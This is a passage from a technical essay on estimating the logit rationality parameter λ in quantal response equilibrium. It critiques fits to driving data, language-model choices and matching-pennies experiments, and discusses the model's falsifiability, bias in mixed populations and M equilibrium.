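Traffic datasets contain large records of human interaction, and several researchers have modelled these interactions with soft equilibria. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, studies cut-ins, in which a driver moves into a tight gap and forces the car behind to react. One driver chooses whether to cut in or stay, and the other chooses whether to yield or carry on. Song learns the payoffs from highD, a collection of vehicle trajectories on German motorways, assuming that the drivers play a quantal response equilibrium.

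The best models predicted more than 75% of outcomes correctly. Since staying is far more common than cutting in, accuracy on the cut-ins is more informative. At most 51.0% of the cut-ins the models predicted happened (precision), and the models predicted at most 49.0% of the cut-ins that did happen (recall). An earlier model with payoffs based on the physics of driving had a precision of 4.4%.

This test uses human data, but it doesn't test the soft equilibrium, because the earlier model also assumes quantal response equilibrium and differs in where its payoffs come from. The earlier model was designed for voluntary lane changes in general, so part of Song's advantage may come from specialising in cut-ins. Without a version that uses exact best responses or another form of noise, the results can't show whether the logit rule contributed to the predictions.

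Pham and colleagues compare their simulator, EvoQRE, with one that assumes exact rationality. Where *Blind Inverse Game Theory* estimates payoffs and temperature together, they take the payoffs as given and fit only λ to human driving. They measure realism by the average number of bits needed to encode a human driver's action, where lower is better. EvoQRE scores 2.83 bits, and the simulator with exactly rational drivers scores 3.44. The latter also lets drivers coordinate through a shared random signal, so rationality isn't the only difference. VBD, a generative model without an equilibrium, scores 2.87, and its difference from EvoQRE is no larger than the reported variation of 0.04 to 0.05 bits.

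Several details weaken the paper's claims further. The results table marks EvoQRE's collision rate of 1.2% as the best, although the simulator with exactly rational drivers has 1.1%. Pham and colleagues say they retrained two of the rival models with matched computing budgets of 72 GPU-hours each, but EvoQRE trained on eight GPUs for 72 hours, or 576 GPU-hours. They also report that each calibration run of 50,000 iterations took 8 GPU-hours, but at the main training run's rate it would have taken 144.

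The most relevant comparison is between values of λ in the same simulator, where the human data need 2.96 bits at λ = 2, 2.81 at λ = 10 and 2.88 at λ = 15. This suggests moderately noisy drivers are more realistic than very noisy or very precise ones, but the differences are small and the paper gives no margins of error.

Pham and colleagues estimate λ at about 9.1 for merging onto motorways and 5.4 for left turns across traffic, and conclude that drivers are more rational when merging. But because of the scale ambiguity, drivers who are equally precise in both manoeuvres will also appear to have a higher λ when merging if the assumed payoffs understate what is at stake there.

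### Language models as players

Estimates of λ for language models are also ambiguous because they depend on the temperature setting T of the software that samples the model's outputs. If the model's probabilities for single-word actions are proportional to exp(λ × payoff), sampling at temperature T makes them proportional to exp((λ/T) × payoff). The same model will then appear twice as rational at T = 0.5 as at T = 1.

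*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) fits λ to the choices of language models in repeated games, all sampled at T = 1. It warns that the estimates reflect both the models' preferences and the sampling procedure, and depend on the unit of payoff. The fit also treats each round as a separate game, although the models may learn between rounds. For these reasons, the paper doesn't interpret λ as a fixed property of a model or compare it with estimates for people.

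## Whether people err as the model says

Most of the tests described so far used simulated players programmed to follow the logit rule. In a laboratory experiment, the players are real people and the experimenter sets the payoffs, so a researcher can check whether players make mistakes less often the larger the payoff they lose, and whether a single λ describes those mistakes.

### Fits to a matching-pennies experiment

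McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the quantal response equilibrium and, in the same paper, fitted its logit version to several sets of experimental data by maximum likelihood. In one of the experiments, by Jack Ochs (1995), subjects played matching pennies many times. Row earned 4 points for a match on Top and Left and 1 point for a match on Bottom and Right, while Column earned 1 point for a mismatch. In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left a fifth of the time.

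Turocy repeated the fits with payoffs converted to US cents of 1982, and obtained the same values of λ:

| Rounds | Observed Top, Left | λ | Fitted Top, Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527, 0.366 | 1.85 | 0.616, 0.383 |
| 17–32 | 0.573, 0.393 | 1.57 | 0.610, 0.405 |
| 33–48 | 0.610, 0.302 | 3.31 | 0.614, 0.301 |
| 49–52 | 0.455, 0.285 | infinite | 0.5, 0.2 |

Row favours Top in the first three blocks, which the logit equilibrium predicts but the Nash equilibrium does not. The logit model fits the third block almost perfectly. In the first block, it is close for Column but overestimates Row's preference for Top.

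McKelvey and Palfrey reported a log-likelihood of −1,747 for the logit model in the first block. Turocy could not reproduce this figure and obtained −2,796, assuming 2,048 plays. His formula gives −1,748 with 1,280 plays, so the two calculations probably differ only in the number of plays. With 1,280 plays, the log-likelihood is −1,822 for the Nash equilibrium and −1,774 if each player chooses between the two actions with equal probability. Nearly two thirds of the logit model's advantage over Nash in this block therefore comes from dropping the Nash prediction, and the rest comes from the way errors depend on payoffs.

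The players in the last block were not exactly rational, even though the estimated λ is infinite. Column played Left 28.5% of the time, which made Top the better action for Row, but Row chose it only 45.5% of the time. Given how often Row played Top, Left was the better action for Column, who mostly chose Right. The estimate is infinite because Row plays Top at least half the time in every logit equilibrium of this game, and the one closest to the observed frequencies is the Nash equilibrium, where λ is infinite.

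A second method of estimating λ gives the opposite answer for these rounds. It computes each action's expected payoff from the observed frequencies, then finds the λ whose logit responses to those payoffs best match the choices. Bland and Turocy prove that the fitted responses yield the same total payoff as the observed choices, unless the estimate of λ is zero, which means uniform play. In the last block both players earned less than they would have by tossing coins, so the estimate is zero. In the first block this method gives 1.01 instead of 1.85.

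The second method also tends to underestimate λ in small samples. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each with a true λ of 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates averaged 1.50. The second method's estimates averaged 1.35, probably because chance variation in the observed frequencies also distorts the payoffs calculated from them. Several methods for learning rewards also take the other players' behaviour from the record, so they may be similarly biased when records are short.

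### Comparisons with other models

A better fit than the Nash equilibrium's is, by itself, weak evidence for the logit model. The model approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows, so the freedom to choose λ can only improve the fit, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) point out in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

Wright and Leyton-Brown avoided this problem by testing models on choices they had not used for fitting. The best predictor in their pooled data was quantal level-k, a model by Stahl and Wilson (1994) that combines payoff-sensitive errors with limited reasoning about the other player. Their data come from unrepeated games, which are a hard test of the assumption of correct beliefs because people have had no chance to learn what others do.

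The two families of models are related. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, let players differ in λ. In heterogeneous QRE, everybody knows the distribution of λ, while in truncated QRE, players underestimate how strongly others respond to payoffs. The cognitive hierarchy model, in which players believe that everyone else reasons less deeply than they do, is a special case of truncated QRE.

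### Carrying λ to another game

If λ measured a stable trait, an observer could estimate it in a game with known payoffs and then use it to infer unknown ones. The early fits give little reason to think this would work. With payoffs again in 1982 cents, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ at about 1.3 for a game with four actions per player studied by Barry O'Neill, and about 0.25 for one with five actions studied by Rapoport and Boebel. The estimate for Ochs's third block was 3.31, about 13 times the Rapoport and Boebel figure.

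Some of this variation is sampling error. In Turocy's simulations with a true λ of 1.5, estimates from 50 plays each ranged from 0 to 5.2, with a standard deviation of 0.78. With 1,280 independent plays the standard deviation would be about 0.15, so the rise from 1.57 to 3.31 within Ochs's experiment is unlikely to be chance. Experience may have made the players more precise, although the estimate fell between the first two blocks.

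The model has also made accurate predictions. In the pricing experiment described earlier, it predicted the subjects' average price to within about 6%, using a λ estimated in a different game.

In a logit model, higher stakes should make players' choices more precise, but the evidence is mixed. Goeree and colleagues describe centipede experiments with potential payoffs of thousands of dollars. Players took the pot sooner than they do for small sums, but still did not reliably take it at the first move. Goeree and colleagues also cite an experiment by Laury and Holt in which choices remained just as variable when payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred.

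Laury and Holt's result is more consistent with a power rule, which gives each action a probability proportional to its payoff raised to the power λ. These probabilities depend only on the ratios of payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by 100 doesn't change them. The two rules also lead to different inferences from the same behaviour. If a demonstrator takes one action three times as often as another and λ is 1, the logit rule implies that the first is worth about 1.1 units more, while the power rule implies that it is worth three times as much.

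### How QRE can explain anything

Haile and colleagues prove that QRE can explain any behaviour in which every action has positive probability, if the modeller can freely choose the mean-zero payoff shocks. This remains true if the shocks to different actions must be independent or must be identically distributed, but not if they must be both.

The last block of Ochs's data illustrates the proof. No logit equilibrium could match this block, in which Row chose Bottom 54.5% of the time although Top was better for Row by 0.425 points. A shock to Bottom of +1 with probability 0.545 and −1.198 otherwise averages zero and reproduces this frequency. A similar shock to Right reproduces Column's frequency, so the two shocks together fit the block exactly.

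The shocks can also have identical distributions if they are dependent. Let Top's shock be uniform between −1.1 and 1.1. Bottom's shock is 1 higher than Top's when that keeps it within the interval, and 1.2 lower otherwise. Both shocks are then uniform over the same interval, but Bottom still looks better 54.5% of the time.

Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit in a single game, however often people play it, is informative only if the assumptions about shocks rule out enough other outcomes. They do not conclude that QRE is wrong.

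### What the restricted versions forbid

In their 2018 reply, Goeree and colleagues call the critique irrelevant because applications nearly always assume independent and identically distributed shocks. They add that the same critique would apply to ordinary logit and probit models of individual choice, where researchers routinely make this assumption. The reply establishes that the models people fit are testable, but not that the assumption about shocks is true, and the objection about duplicate actions gives a reason to doubt it.

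The four regularity conditions, one of which requires people to choose better actions more often than worse ones, offer a firmer defence. Goeree and colleagues impose them directly on behaviour instead of deriving them from assumptions about shocks. Play in the last Ochs block violates that requirement, since both players chose their worse action more often.

Shocks with unequal variances can violate the conditions even without an artificial construction. Suppose three options pay 1, 2 and 3, with independent normal shocks whose variance is 10 for the first and 0.01 for the others. The worst option then looks best about 26% of the time and the middle one almost never. Goeree and colleagues give the first figure as about one half, which would need a much larger variance, but either way the worst option is chosen more often than the middle one. They knew of no systematic evidence that people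 behave like this.

The logit form forbids much more than the four conditions do, as a zero-sum game in Haile and colleagues' paper illustrates. The table gives Row's payoffs:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 15 | 0 | −2 |
| **A2** | 0 | −15 | −1 |
| **A3** | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Column's position mirrors Row's, with B2 in the role of A1 and B1 in the role of A2. There is one logit equilibrium for each λ, so all the possible predictions lie on a single curve:

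| λ | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

Suppose Row instead played A1, A2 and A3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, and Column did the same in its mirrored role. Row's expected payoffs from the three actions would be 0.5, −6.5 and 0.9. Row plays better actions more often, so the regularity conditions permit this behaviour. But no logit equilibrium matches it, because the same λ must explain every pair of actions, and the ratio of the probabilities of A1 and A2 implies a λ of 0.20, while the ratio for A3 and A1 implies 0.56.

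In smaller games the logit form may rule out very little. If an action is better by a known amount and people choose it more than half the time, some λ fits that frequency exactly. In an asymmetric matching-pennies game, the main restriction is that both players share one λ. If each player may have their own, the logit model can produce every outcome that the regularity conditions allow. For Ochs's first block, a λ of 0.47 for Row and 9.1 for Column fits perfectly. Those values would make Column nearly 20 times as precise as Row, a difference that would need confirming in another game. Haile and colleagues note that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) also found that a common λ failed in asymmetric 2×2 games, and proposed separate ones.

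Other versions lie between these extremes. Friedman and Mauersberger add symmetry across players and actions to the regularity conditions, which narrows the predictions without choosing a formula. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* shows that its model is as unfalsifiable as general QRE when the modeller may choose beliefs freely, but becomes testable once each action's error distribution is fixed. The paper's evidence on behaviour comes from simulations, so it doesn't show which restriction fits real people.

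### Testing QRE without choosing an error distribution

Researchers can test QRE without knowing how the shocks are distributed by comparing several games, as long as the distribution is the same across them. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018) developed such a test in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, using an approach that Haile and colleagues had suggested.

A player with additive random shocks behaves as if maximising expected payoff minus a cost c(p) that depends only on the choice probabilities p. For the logit rule, the cost is −τ times the entropy. Suppose that the expected payoffs are u in one game and v in another, and the player responds with probabilities p and q. Since p is optimal in the first game and q in the second,

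Σ u(a)p(a) − c(p) ≥ Σ u(a)q(a) − c(q),

Σ v(a)q(a) − c(q) ≥ Σ v(a)p(a) − c(p).

Adding the two lines removes the unknown cost and leaves

Σ (v(a) − u(a))(q(a) − p(a)) ≥ 0.

Probability must move, on balance, towards the actions whose payoffs have risen. Applying the same argument to a cycle of three or more games gives further inequalities, which together make up a condition called *cyclic monotonicity*. If there are only two actions, comparing the games in pairs is enough.

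Ochs's data are an example if we treat the blocks as separate games. Between the second and third blocks, Top's advantage for Row fell from 0.97 to 0.51 points because Column played Left less often, but Row's frequency of Top rose from 0.573 to 0.610. No fixed distribution of shocks allows Top to become more frequent as its advantage shrinks. The logit fits accommodate the rise by doubling λ, which means that the players' errors became smaller with experience, but the test assumes that this doesn't happen.

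Melo and colleagues ran their own experiment with a series of matching-pennies games. They soundly rejected QRE for the pooled data, but when they tested each subject separately, they failed to reject it for more than half. The results also differed substantially between Row and Column players.

Melo and colleagues see this as a sign that people differ greatly. But differences in precision alone could not have caused the pooled rejection. If everyone faces the same expected payoffs and each person's frequencies move in the direction QRE predicts, the average does too. Some subjects must have moved in the wrong direction or acted on payoffs other than those in the test, for example because they were risk-averse or had false beliefs about their opponents. The individual results are also weaker evidence for QRE than they seem, because each person made few choices and a test with little data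 rarely rejects a model.

### Why a mixed population looks less rational

Even if every person follows the logit rule exactly, a single λ misdescribes a group whose members have different values of λ. Golman (2011), in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality*, proves that in a symmetric game with two actions of unequal payoff, the λ that matches the group's behaviour is lower than the average of its members' values.

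His example is a game that Guyer and Rapoport gave to 214 subjects in 1972. Action A always pays 1 more than action B, and people chose A 90% of the time. If everyone has the same λ, it is log 9, or about 2.20. But the same 90% results if half the people have a λ of 1.52 and choose A 82% of the time, while the other half have a λ of 3.85 and choose it 98% of the time. The average λ is then 2.68.

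The bias arises because extra precision has diminishing returns. Raising a careless person's λ prevents many mistakes, while someone who already errs in only 2% of choices has few left to prevent. The less precise members therefore have more influence on the group's error rate, and their influence grows with the payoff gap:

| Payoff gap | Group's choice of the better action | Single λ that fits |
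|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 2.68 |
| 1 | 90.0% | 2.20 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 1.75 |
| 10 | almost 100% | 1.59 |

The fitted λ approaches the average λ as the gap shrinks, and the λ of the least precise person as the gap grows. An observer who estimates a λ of 2.20 from the game with a gap of 1 and applies it to the game with a gap of 3 will infer a gap of only 2.4.

More extreme mixtures of subjects can make the estimated λ useless in another game. Suppose half of Guyer and Rapoport's subjects had a λ of 1.39 and the rest almost never erred. If the payoffs were a hundredth as large, the fitted λ would be 108 instead of 2.20, even though each subject's own λ stayed the same.

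Golman simulated games with more actions. The single λ was below the average λ in 93% of about 8,000 trials, and its mean was 85% of the average. He also reports that a logit model with varying λ improved Rogers and colleagues' fit to data pooled across games. An observer with enough records of each person could avoid the bias by estimating each λ separately, but could not do this with a large dataset of strangers who each act a few times.

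### Errors with a direction

In a mixed group of logit players, everyone still chooses better actions more often than worse ones. But some human errors favour a particular wrong action. A person may give in to a temptation they had planned to resist, hold a false belief or misread the rules. The logit model does not represent such errors, so an observer who uses it will attribute them to the person's preferences or to noise.

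Suppose someone chooses each evening between watching a late film, which is worth 2 that night, and going to bed, which is worth 3 the next day. This person gives half weight to anything that is not immediate, so in the evening sleep feels worth 1.5, and at τ = 0.5 the person watches the film 73% of the time. An observer who knows τ and the value of the film, but not the bias towards the present, will wrongly conclude that sleep is worth 1.5, and will become more confident in this after observing more evenings.

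Now suppose that the same person can set a timer in the morning that will switch off the television at night. Both payoffs are then in the future, so television feels worth 1 and sleep 1.5, and the person sets the timer 73% of the time. From the mornings alone, the observer would infer that sleep is worth 2.5. Combining equal numbers of mornings and evenings gives 2, because the morning preference for sleep cancels the evening preference for television. An observer who already knew the true values would estimate λ as zero from the combined record, which would mean that the person was choosing at random.

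The inconsistency between mornings and evenings reveals the bias. An observer who sees only the evenings cannot detect it, and might remove the timer, believing that the person prefers films.

Changing the stakes can expose other kinds of systematic error. In Guyer and Rapoport's game, a tenth of the subjects may have misread the payoff table while everyone else chose perfectly. If so, the misreaders would still choose B if all payoffs were ten times larger, and its frequency would remain at 10%. The logit rule with λ = log 9 predicts that B's frequency would fall to about 3 in 10 billion.

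Kim and colleagues' 2026 experiments with portals and tool calls provide the most recent evidence on how such errors distort inferred rewards. Their demonstrators were simulated, but human data show a related problem. Haile and colleagues report that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed shocks in a matching-pennies experiment, and could fit the data only after adding a risk-aversion parameter. The payoffs that mattered to the subjects apparently differed from the sums of money in the table. Such a discrepancy would be much harder to notice when observing natural behaviour, where there is no table of payoffs to compare with the choices.

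Language models could also make systematic errors, and an estimate of λ alone can't show whether a model errs at random or consistently misunderstands a rule.

### Keeping only the order of the actions

Jacob Goeree and Philippos Louis have proposed a concept that avoids both the logit formula and correct beliefs. An *M equilibrium* is a set of possible choices and beliefs that satisfy two conditions:

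1. Players choose actions more often the better they believe them to be.
2. Their beliefs rank the actions in the same order as the others' actual behaviour does.

Players' beliefs may therefore be wrong, and may differ, as long as they don't change which action looks better. There is also no λ to estimate.

In Ochs's game, the M equilibrium includes every combination in which Row plays Top more than half the time and Column plays Left between 20% and 50% of the time. The concept allows Row to expect Left 90% of the time when Column plays it 30% of the time, because Top is better in either case. The set covers 15% of all combinations. The first three blocks of data fall inside it and the last falls outside, so the concept does not accept every result.

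The regularity conditions allow exactly the same choices as M equilibrium in this game, but they also predict how behaviour changes when payoffs change. If Row's payoff for the match on Top and Left rises from 4 to 9 and the response functions stay the same, Row must play Top more often in a regular QRE. M equilibrium only extends the permitted range for Left down to 10%, so Row may play Top more often, less often or as often as before.

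The share of possible outcomes that M equilibria cover shrinks rapidly as players or actions are added, so their predictions are more specific in larger games. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* nevertheless warns, citing Goeree and Garcia-Pola (2023), that the equilibrium sets may be too permissive for some applications.

An observer can infer much less about payoffs under these weaker assumptions. In the Stag and Hare game at τ = 1, the logit rule let an observer calculate the exact value of 0.941α − 0.059β, where α is the advantage of Stag against Stag and β the advantage of Hare against Hare. Under M equilibrium, the observer can infer from the same record only that this value is positive, so β could be anything below about 16α. The observer also can no longer use the frequency of mistakes to infer how much they reduce a player's payoff.
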